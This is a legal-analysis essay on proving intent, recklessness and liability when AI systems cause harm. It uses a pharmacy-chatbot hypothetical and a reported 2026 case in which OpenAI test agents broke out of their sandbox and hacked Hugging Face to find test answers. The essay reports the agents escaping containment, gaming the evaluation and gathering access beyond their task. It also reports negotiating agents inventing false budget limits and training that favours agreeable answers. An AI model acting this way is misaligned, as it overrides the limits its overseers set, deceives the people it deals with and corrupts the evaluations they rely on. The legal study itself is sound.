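# Reading intent into AI systems from training, policies and deployment choices

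## What intent and recklessness mean, and how an AI system gets its behaviour

Under many legal rules, people are to blame only for harm that they intended, knew about or consciously risked. Lawyers call the required state of mind mens rea. This requirement is hard to apply when an AI system causes the harm, because software performed the act and the people who built and ran it may not have wanted the harm.

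Company law faced a similar difficulty much earlier. A company has no mind, so for centuries sceptics argued that it could not commit a crime that requires one. The US Supreme Court held in 1909 that a corporation can be criminally responsible, but sceptics have continued to object, as Thomas recounts in *How and Why Corporations Became (and Remain) Persons Under the Criminal Law*. Courts and legislatures have looked for a company's state of mind in its senior managers (identification), in the sum of what its employees knew (aggregation) and in its policies and habits (corporate culture). It is still unsettled how much of this applies to companies that make and use AI, and whether any of it applies to the AI systems themselves.

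In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain licenses a language model from an AI company and uses it as a chatbot on its website. The chain instructs the chatbot to be friendly and to settle questions without sending people to the phone line. A customer with flu asks whether she can take a cold remedy on top of the paracetamol she is already taking. The remedy also contains paracetamol, but the chatbot says yes. She takes both for several days and ends up in hospital with liver damage, which nobody at either company wanted.

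It is easy to confuse three questions here. The first is what the chatbot's behaviour was aimed at. Training may have rewarded answers that people liked, and people like to hear that their plans are fine. The second is what the company wanted, which was probably fewer phone calls. The third is what the company knew. Perhaps a tester had reported this exact mistake in March and nobody fixed it.

A company can sincerely want safe advice and still run a system whose training pushed it towards agreeable advice, and it may or may not know this. Proof that the chatbot was "trying" to please the customer, whatever that turns out to mean, would not show whether any person foresaw the harm.

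### The four levels of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures, divides fault into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The examples below assume that a single manager is in charge of the pharmacy's chatbot, because deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's is a separate problem.

A person acts purposely towards a result when their "conscious object" is to cause it. A fraudster who sets up a chatbot to trick pensioners out of their savings acts purposely towards that result, even though the chatbot generates the words.

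A person acts with knowledge of a result when they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Suppose the pharmacy's tests show that the chatbot approves the paracetamol combination every time anyone asks, and hundreds of customers ask each week. A manager who launches it anyway knows that customers will get dangerous advice, even if the manager badly wants everyone to stay well.

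A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". For example, tests occasionally reveal a mistake in an AI system, and a manager reads and understands the report but launches on schedule because a competitor is about to launch.

A person can be negligent without being aware of a risk, if they should have noticed it. Nobody at the pharmacy thought to test questions about medicines, a startling omission for a pharmacy. The Code sets a higher bar for negligence than an ordinary civil claim does, because it requires the failure to see the risk to be a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take.

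Proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs recklessness can prove knowledge or purpose instead. Where an offence specifies no level, recklessness is enough by default under the Code. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, see recklessness as a promising route for AI cases because it moves attention from the moment of harm to the decision to deploy. Recklessness does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact sentence the chatbot produced.

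Scale blurs the line between knowledge and recklessness. Suppose one medicine answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the chatbot gives 50,000 such answers a week. Any single answer is almost certainly fine. But the manager should expect about five dangerous ones a week, and the chance of a week with none is below 1 per cent. If the relevant conduct is one answer, the risk is tiny. If it is the launch, dangerous advice to somebody is practically certain. The Code's definition does not settle which of these to count. (Injury is rarer than dangerous advice, because some customers will read the packet.)

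### The elements of recklessness

A defendant is reckless if they were aware of a risk and took it when doing so was unacceptable, given what they knew. The court or jury judges whether taking the risk was acceptable, even if the defendant thought it was. The American, English and Australian tests share this structure but differ in the details.

| Test | How big a risk | What the defendant must have been aware of | When taking the risk is wrong |
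| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02 | Substantial | The risk, which the defendant consciously disregards | It is unjustifiable, and disregarding it is a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct |
| England, *R v G* (2003) | A risk, with no adjective | The risk | It is unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 5.4 | Substantial | A substantial risk | It is unjustifiable in the circumstances the defendant knew |

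In *R v G*, the House of Lords restored the requirement in English law that a reckless defendant be aware of the risk. Under the earlier case of *Caldwell*, a person could be reckless by giving no thought to an obvious risk. *R v G* concerned criminal damage, but Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues (2024) think it likely that its test covers all statutory offences of recklessness unless Parliament has provided otherwise. Their *Crown Court Compendium*, which English judges use when directing juries, adds that a defendant who pushes a risk out of mind has still been aware of it. An executive who reads a bad test report and then resolves to stop thinking about it would therefore still have been aware of the risk it showed.

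Australian law also requires awareness of the risk. The Attorney-General's Department, in *5.4 Recklessness*, its commentary on the section, gives the example of a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol and causes an explosion. The danger is so obvious that the motorist probably was not thinking about it, which would be negligence at most. The obviousness of a risk is evidence that someone was aware of it, but does not prove it. So showing that everyone in the AI industry knows that chatbots make things up would not be enough to prove that a particular manager was aware of the risk, although a manager from that industry would struggle to claim ignorance.

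A conviction can depend on whether the defendant was aware of the risk. In *R v BCZ* (2025), a father appealed to the English Court of Appeal against his conviction for cruelty to his four-year-old son, whose ear he had pulled. The trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether the father realised that he might cause unnecessary suffering, and nobody had asked the father. The appeal judges refused to decide this themselves and allowed the appeal.

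They also left open a point of law on which lawyers disagree. The English definition of recklessness covers awareness of a circumstance as well as awareness of a result, but the requirement of unreasonableness may apply to both or only to results. A chatbot user's age is a circumstance. If the requirement applies only to results, as the prosecution would argue, a manager who knows that some users may be children is reckless about that fact, however sensible it was to offer the service. That reading would cover almost every chatbot open to the public, though the prosecution would still have to prove the rest of the offence.

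The Attorney-General's Department concedes that the word "substantial" in "substantial risk" is vague and suspects that the drafters chose it for that reason. A risk can be substantial without being more likely than not. The test is how a reasonable observer would have seen the risk at the time, without knowing the outcome. The likelihood that a person must foresee to be reckless also varies between Australian states. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, Victoria requires foresight that harm will probably occur, while New South Wales requires only foresight that it possibly will, except in murder cases. A manager who foresaw a small but real chance of serious injury could therefore be reckless under New South Wales law but not under Victorian law.

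There is much less law on when a risk is justified. The usual example is a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation because nothing else might prolong the patient's life. The Attorney-General's Department knew of no reported case in which a defendant had defeated a charge of recklessness by arguing that the risk was justified. It said this was partly because prosecutors tend not to charge people for taking sensible risks. Cases about AI products may be more likely to reach court. A pharmacy chatbot could give thousands of people useful advice for every one it harms, and a jury would have little precedent to help it weigh the benefit against the harm.

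### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects, as when a manager who suspects a problem chooses not to hear the details. The law can treat this as knowing the fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

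The US Supreme Court (2011) set out a stricter version in *Global-Tech v SEB*, a patent dispute over a deep fryer. The manufacturer Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that a defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness does not require those deliberate steps, so wilful blindness is harder to prove.

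English judges make much the same distinction. In a 1951 case that Maddison and colleagues quote, Mr Justice Devlin saw "a vast distinction" between deliberately refraining from asking and merely failing to ask what a prudent person would. An English jury may treat a deliberate decision not to ask as evidence that the defendant knew, but it does not have to.

Gervais and Nay apply the doctrine to AI. They argue that because companies can stress-test their systems, failing to do so in a high-risk setting may support an inference that the company was aware of the danger. That inference seems too hasty when the company has no particular suspicion. A manager who skips the tests to save money has, in Devlin's terms, neglected to ask, and does not hold the belief that the Supreme Court requires. The case is different if the manager cancels the medicine tests after a worrying pilot.

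### Relatives in civil law

Civil courts use similar ideas, usually when a claimant wants more than ordinary compensation. Under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, a court can award damages meant to punish a defendant guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. According to Shouse Law Group, a California law firm, malice includes both an intent to injure and "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of someone's rights or safety. The firm's example is a restaurant that knowingly serves dairy to a customer who has mentioned an allergy. Conscious disregard is close to recklessness, but because the conduct must also be despicable, some reckless defendants will not have to pay punitive damages.

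In American defamation law, "actual malice" means knowing that a statement is false or showing reckless disregard for whether it is. It has little to do with spite. Public officials who sue over a false statement have had to prove actual malice since *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *St. Amant v Thompson* (1968), the Court explained that reckless disregard means the speaker in fact had serious doubts about the truth. Failing to check is not enough by itself. Here too, the claimant has to prove the speaker's state of mind.

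### Proving what someone had in mind

Since nobody can observe a state of mind, courts infer it. Maddison and colleagues advise judges to tell juries to draw conclusions from what the defendant did and said before, during and after the event. In one of their examples, a defendant admits pouring paraffin through a letterbox and setting it alight, but claims to have meant only to frighten the person inside. The jury can still find an intent to kill or seriously injure if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this.

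Under an English statute of 1967, a jury need not conclude that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. The jury has to look at all the evidence, which in a case about a chatbot would include test reports, launch approvals, complaints and internal messages. A prompt apology to the customer with liver damage would be weak evidence of what the manager knew at launch, because later regret does not change an earlier state of mind.

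How strong the inference must be depends on the kind of case. Criminal prosecutors must prove fault beyond reasonable doubt, and *What are the Mental Elements for Criminal Code Act Offences?*, by Sydney Criminal Lawyers, describes the same rule for most Australian offences. English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure", but a survey in *Are you sure?*, by McKeown, Keane and Stares, points to a serious risk that jurors take this to mean absolutely certain.

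In an ordinary civil case, the claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. Americans call this a preponderance of the evidence, and English and Australian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. "Clear and convincing evidence" is an American standard between the civil and criminal ones. It applies to actual malice and, in California, to punitive damages, for which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025) provides the jury instruction. The same folder of test reports might therefore be enough to win the customer compensation but far from enough for a conviction.

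### How an AI system gets its behaviour

To apply any of this to the pharmacy's chatbot, a court has to work out who made which choices. The developer is the company that trained and released the model. The deployer is the company that used it in its own product, here the pharmacy chain.

The developer starts with pretraining, in which it collects an enormous body of text and has the model predict the next fragment of a word. After each batch, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make the right continuation more probable. The training objective is the measure that training pushes a model to score well on, and at this stage it is accurate prediction. Truth matters only as far as it helps prediction, so a model that has learned from medical textbooks and from bad advice on internet forums can continue either kind of text.

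Reinforcement learning from feedback comes next, and turns a predictor of text into something more like an assistant. In the classic version, the model writes several answers to the same question and people choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then uses its scores to adjust the first model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. Developers also use other AI models as judges, and for tasks such as programming they can check automatically whether the code runs correctly. The developer decides who or what scores the answers and by what instructions, but does not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so it can be unsure what the model learned even when it knows exactly what it rewarded.

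Many developers also write a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to describe how their models should behave. They can use it to instruct raters, produce training examples and check the finished model. A computer does not execute the specification rule by rule, as it does ordinary program code, and a model can depart from it.

Deployers influence a model's behaviour mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users often cannot see. The system prompt changes only the text the model responds to, not its weights, so a deployer can rewrite it in minutes. The pharmacy's instruction to keep people off the phone line was in the system prompt. A developer that runs its own public chatbot is also the deployer and writes the system prompt itself.

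A system prompt rarely determines everything an AI system does. Gervais and Nay ran 100 negotiations between AI agents that had goals but no script. Without being told to, the agents invented budget ceilings and cited cost constraints that were not in their original objectives. These were controlled experiments with one set-up, so they show that a system can produce deception nobody requested, but not how often this happens in real products.

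Before release, the developer tests the model by running standard sets of questions and having people try to provoke harmful answers, which is called red-teaming. The deployer can then test the model inside its own product, with its own system prompt and the questions its customers are likely to ask. A kind of harmful error becomes a known failure mode once either company has observed it or been told about it.

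Control is often less clearly divided than this. Some deployers train a licensed model further on their own data, and a deployer that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, can alter it without the developer's knowledge. The Attorney-General's Department explains that a "result" under Australia's federal criminal code means a result of the defendant's own conduct. A person who sells a weapon is therefore not reckless about what the customer does with it, although a legislature can make it an offence to create that risk. A developer could similarly argue that it was not reckless about a deployer's choices.

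Each company also has only some of the relevant information. The pharmacy chain cannot inspect the training data and may never see the developer's internal test results. The developer may not know that the chain told the chatbot to avoid the phone line, where a pharmacist might have caught the mistake.

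## Deciding whether a state of mind is needed, and whose

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit security flaws. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for answers to the test.

A person who did this would almost certainly face criminal charges. But no person appears to have intended it, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something close to an indictment with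 a confession in it. That replacement, though, adds a guilty person who was not in the original account, because a jury can ask what an employee knew and wanted.

### What existing hacking laws require

Prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), the FBI director suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue only people who had created models in order to commit crimes. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya also sees a possible gap in the UK's 1990 hacking statute, because it is unclear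 whether releasing a dangerous system carelessly or recklessly is, or should be, an offence.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks prosecutors could still prove knowledge, because only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it did not know its agents might do this. By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed similar incidents. But knowing that agents can break into other companies is different from knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in. Kajunju's argument therefore supports recklessness better than knowledge, unless break-ins become so regular that a company running enough tests is practically certain to cause one.

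Two lawsuits over the incident apply the word "knowingly" to different conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued in September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused the access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Attorney General sued in November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

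The state's version should be easier to prove. OpenAI has disclosed that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards", so the dispute would be over whether it knew the remaining safeguards were inadequate. LASST has to connect someone's knowledge to the break-in itself. It relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute removes that defense but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI".

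### Replacing intent with a standard of care

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for a guilty mind in cases like this. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare an AI program to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. They argue that today's programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could therefore escape it by giving an employee's job to a program.

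They propose two ways around this. Where a rule requires intent, courts should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did. Courts should also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever those people had in mind. Both techniques are old. Contract law holds people to what their words would mean to a reasonable listener, and a careless driver who believed he was driving well still has to pay damages.

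Ayres and Balkin treat AI differently from a human defendant because a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened out of acting. American law often requires proof of a guilty mind so that people are not frightened out of doing lawful things. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for sending threatening messages had some awareness of how threatening they were, because otherwise people might censor themselves.

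Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a politician's crimes and it invents several. The politician would normally have to prove actual malice, which makes no sense for a program. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a product with a possible design defect and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training text, filtering harmful output, testing, and fixing problems as they appeared. The ordinary rules would still apply to human users, so a user who prompted the chatbot to get damaging material about the politician, true or not, and then published it would have acted with actual malice.

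The program's developers do have liberty, however, and the threat of liability can make them too cautious. A company that had to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a malicious liar merely because some people would like to hear the lie. That reply does not address careless errors, which the actual malice rule now protects. A better reply is that a developer who takes reasonable care would not be liable.

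This reply works for compensation but is less convincing for punishment. Ayres and Balkin state their proposal broadly enough to cover rules that require recklessness, knowledge or purpose, so on a literal reading a careless engineer could be guilty of a crime that requires purpose. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are about civil liability, where the proposal is strongest. Under the proposal, a court in the Hugging Face case would ask whether a careful company would have run those tests with those safeguards.

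### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay agree that AI systems should not be defendants, but they would keep the concept of intent. In their theory, courts use intent as a tool to allocate responsibility and have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts to do so. They cite *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer.

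On this view, a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the particular rule. It could treat the conduct as intentional in a contract dispute but not in a criminal trial. The people behind the system remain responsible, as an employer answers for an employee, and the AI does not become a legal person.

Two experiments tested whether AI agents show the behaviour from which courts infer intent in people. In one, researchers asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system, and sabotaged the work in up to four ways: missing software components, blocked file permissions, network port conflicts and a settings file that became corrupted halfway through. They ran fifty trials, varied the order and severity of the failures at random and logged the agent's reasoning.

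The agent never switched to a different goal in any trial, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. Oddly, it completed the task most often when all four failures occurred at once. Small repairs could not work then, so it started over with another method, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials counted as giving up, it had written complete code that the sabotaged machine could not run. Gervais and Nay compare this behavior to that of a person who keeps adapting to obstacles, from which a court would normally infer purpose.

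In the other experiment, the negotiation in which agents invented budget ceilings, two agents bargained over a software licence. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, keep its options flexible and obtain the source code, while the seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the agreements contained terms that were in neither agent's instructions.

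Gervais and Nay acknowledge the controlled conditions as a limit, but there are other reasons for caution. They did not compare the agents with human programmers or negotiators. Fifty trials is also a small number, since an agent that abandoned its goal nearly 6 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all fifty without doing so. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as more evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI tool helped to judge whether AI agents had behaved purposefully.

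The Hugging Face incident supports half of their finding. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. But it reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting things the group might use, such as access and information. Real agents can evidently drift from their goals in conditions the experiment did not include.

Persistence is also not enough to establish blame. A burglar who tries the door, then the window, then the skylight obviously wants to get in, and the wish is his own. The agents' wish to pass the test, if that is the right word, came from the task OpenAI had set. Their persistence is good evidence of what they were pursuing, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI chose or accepted the means.

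Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The table shows how they apply to the hypothetical pharmacy chatbot that approved a dangerous combination of medicines and to the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

| Factor | Pharmacy chatbot | Hugging Face agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy and initiative | Low: it answered the question in front of it | High: they found their own targets and methods |
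| Goal persistence | Little to observe in one answer | High: they continued for days |
| Inducement of reliance | High: it was friendly and carried a pharmacy's name | None: nobody at Hugging Face relied on them |
| Opacity | High: nobody can be sure why it said yes | Mixed: the behaviour is hard to explain, but logs of their reasoning survive |
| Deployment context | High risk: health advice to the public | A private test, but of hacking, with reduced safeguards |

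The factors give almost opposite results in the two cases, and Gervais and Nay do not assign them weights. They regard this flexibility as an advantage. The bigger problem is that only autonomy and persistence bear much on whether the conduct was aimed at anything. A chatbot that answered medical questions by tossing a coin could still be opaque, trusted and dangerous. Gervais and Nay would reply that their factors are reasons for holding somebody responsible, not ways of detecting a hidden purpose. That is a fair answer, but it limits how a court can use the result. A finding that the chatbot's conduct was "intentional" in this sense could help the injured customer recover compensation, but it would not help establish whether a manager foresaw her injury.

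### Counting the AI's conduct as the company's

A more direct solution is to treat the AI system as the company's employee. Under American law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The doctrine is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", and it has always assumed a human employee.

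Mihailis Diamantis, an American scholar of corporate crime, thinks this assumption is out of date. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) draws on the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on. Diamantis argues that a company's mind can likewise include the automated systems it relies on, so a court could sometimes treat the company as knowing what its systems store and intending what they decide. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises the practical proposal that the law should treat an AI's acts as those of the company that controls it and gains from its work.

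This proposal would close a loophole. A bank would be liable if its loan officer turned away applicants because of their race, and it should not be able to avoid liability by buying software that does the same. But the proposal makes it easier to establish the act than the state of mind. Diamantis would infer the mental state from patterns of harmful conduct, and Slabe objects that such patterns may be difficult to prove.

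About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's complaint cites an independent investigation in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. If a court attributed that reasoning to OpenAI, the company would be treated as having knowingly hacked Hugging Face, even though no human at OpenAI knew about it. Supporters would say that OpenAI chose to delegate the work and should accept the consequences. Opponents would see this result as a reason to reject the theory, because a criminal conviction is supposed to condemn someone for a choice they made.

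The benefit requirement also causes difficulty. OpenAI was trying to measure what its models could do, and agents that cheat ruin the measurement. OpenAI says the attempt to cheat did not even improve the agents' scores. Similarly, an employee who burgled a rival's office to pass a staff exam would not obviously be acting for the employer.

Slabe also objects that respondeat superior ignores a company's precautions. Once an employee has committed the crime, a company with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none. American prosecutors and judges soften this result by considering a company's compliance efforts when they decide on charges and sentences. But whether the company was careful, which most people would want a trial to decide, is still left to the prosecutor's discretion.

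### When to examine the programmer's mind

If a court decides that a human state of mind is needed, it then has to choose when to assess it, because the people who build an AI system may know little when they start and a great deal by the time somebody gets hurt. The best-known decision on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling in *Quoine v B2C2*.

The trading firm B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. Its programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the exchange had too few orders for the program to calculate a sensible price. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine left its order book nearly empty. The exchange automatically closed some customers' positions, which made them buy ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

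Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. A court can set a contract aside on this ground if the other side knew of the mistake, but programs had made these trades without any human watching. The majority therefore examined the programmer's state of mind, starting from when the programmer wrote the program. It asked whether the programmer had foreseen that only somebody making a mistake would accept such a price, and had set out to exploit the mistake. It found that the programmer had not, so B2C2 won on this point. The majority added that anything the programmer learned between writing the program and the trades could also count. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have thought, which was plainly that something had gone wrong.

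The judges emphasised that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, but the important difference is that in *Quoine* a person had picked the number 10 for a reason, which the court could ask about, whereas nobody picked the pharmacy chatbot's answer about paracetamol. Even if an engineer set a model to give the same answer to a question every time, nobody could have read that answer in the model's weights beforehand.

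Parts of the reasoning carry over. A system prompt is much like the fallback price, because somebody wrote it in advance to control what the system would do later. A court could ask the pharmacy manager why the chatbot had to keep customers off the phone line. The court could also ask the developer why it chose its training objective, although the objective is further removed from any single answer the chatbot gives. In both cases the court would learn why a person made a choice, but it would still need evidence that the person foresaw where the choice might lead.

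The majority's willingness to count later knowledge is probably more useful for trained systems than its starting point. OpenAI trained the models in May and June 2026, and restarted the evaluations in July after dealing with a security problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A court that looked only at the start of training would ignore those signs, and one that looked only at the moment of the break-in would find no human making a decision. The restart seems a more sensible place to look because it was a human decision made after some of the warnings, though whether the people who made it had understood those warnings is a separate question.

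*Quoine* is a decision about mistakes in contracts, and no court has to follow it in a criminal case or outside Singapore. It is useful mainly as an example of judges moving the inquiry back from when a program acted to when a person last had control over it.

### Routes that need no proof of intent

A claimant or prosecutor can often avoid having to prove intent by choosing a rule that does not require it, though these rules differ a good deal in what else they require.

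Negligence in civil law is the most familiar option. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. The pharmacy's customer could rely on the failure to test how the system answered questions about medicines, without showing that anyone thought about the risk. The main objection is that claimants may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a system that its own makers cannot fully explain. Gervais and Nay reply that courts can draw conclusions against a company that controlled a system and cannot reconstruct what the system did, which would also give companies a reason to keep good logs. In many cases, the carelessness is also something ordinary, such as a missing test.

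Civil claims also need someone willing to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, and Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. LASST had to show an injury of its own and pointed to dozens of hours its staff had spent on briefings about the incident. Public authorities can fill some of the gap, as California's Attorney General is trying to do.

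Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. According to Slabe, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs with other unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, drew a similar comparison when he told ABC News that the owner of a tiger is responsible for failing to lock the cage. The actual rule for tigers is harsher, because the owner has to pay even if the tiger escaped from a locked cage.

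For domestic animals, the usual American rule is that the keeper is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is abnormally dangerous. It is therefore arguable whether an AI model should be treated like a wild animal or a domestic one. An agent being tested for its hacking skills seems closer to a wild animal such as a tiger. A pharmacy chatbot is more like a dog that may or may not have bitten someone before, and under the rule for domestic animals the claimant would again have to prove what the company knew.

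The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work. Slabe, who has some sympathy for Weil's proposal, contrasts AI with the transport of nuclear waste, which society can reduce with little loss. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit may produce too little. The reply is that a developer that rarely causes harm will rarely have to pay, and that insurance can spread the cost. Gervais and Nay also suggest pooled compensation funds. This reply seems persuasive for ordinary accidents, but less so for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have.

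Endangerment offences punish people for creating a danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, for instance, makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. That could cover a medical chatbot, but not an attack on computer systems that puts nobody in physical danger. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures create similar offences for deploying poorly controlled AI. Prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster or prove that anyone intended harm, but if the new offences followed section 211.2, they would still have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk.

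The main worry about endangerment offences is that vague ones would deter companies from harmless work, since almost any AI system creates some risk. Gervais and Nay respond that legislatures should restrict these offences to high-risk settings. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have taken a different approach, with a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be convicted of a crime under the bill even if it was unaware of the danger.

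Slabe proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, prosecutors must prove that somebody associated with a large organisation, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

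In the AI version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the Hugging Face incident would qualify if the damage was great enough. The company could then defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The burden falls on the company because it holds most of the evidence, and the trial would be a public examination of its safeguards.

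Reversing the burden is a serious step in criminal law, because a company could be convicted when the evidence about its precautions was evenly balanced. Slabe answers that American law already contains similar offences. In *United States v Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company president for insanitary conditions in a food warehouse, without requiring proof that he had personally caused them. Slabe also cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. But that crime requires a wilful failure, so it is a weak precedent for punishing a company without proof of fault.

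The AI offence would also differ from section 199 in having no underlying crime, which Slabe presents as an advantage. In a British prosecution, there must first be a fraud, and fraud requires a dishonest person. Without that requirement, prosecutors would not have to fit an AI system's conduct to the definition of hacking or fraud, but the offence would also lose the element that made the conduct wrong. A trading model could ruin a competitor by lawfully offering better prices, and the competitor would have suffered harm. Parliament or Congress would therefore have to define the harm carefully, perhaps by listing injuries, unauthorised access to computers and damage to property.

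The wording would also need attention, because Slabe's defendant must have "developed and deployed" the system. The pharmacy chain deployed its chatbot but did not develop the model, so it would not be covered, even though it wrote the instruction to keep customers off the phone. Changing "and" to "or" would cover the chain, but also every small shop that adds a chatbot to its website, which may be why section 199 applies only to large organisations.

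### Choosing a route

In practice, a lawyer or investigator could work through the choice in this order.

1. Decide what the case is for. Compensation points towards negligence or strict liability, and stopping a practice towards an injunction. Punishment will usually require fault.
2. Read the rule and find the mental element, if it has one. Then work out what that element applies to. Knowing that safeguards are weak and knowing that an agent is inside somebody else's computers are different facts, and need different evidence.
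3. If the rule has no mental element, leave intent alone. Collect evidence of the harm and its cause and, unless liability is strict, of the precautions that the company took or could have taken.
4. If there is one, identify a human decision that it could apply to, such as choosing a training objective, writing a system prompt, releasing a product or restarting a test. Put a date on the decision and disregard whatever people learned afterwards.
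5. Check whether any law treats the AI system's conduct as the company's, or rules out the excuse that the AI acted alone. Do not assume that such a law also supplies the company's knowledge.
6. If the defendant is a company, find out whose knowledge counts as its own.

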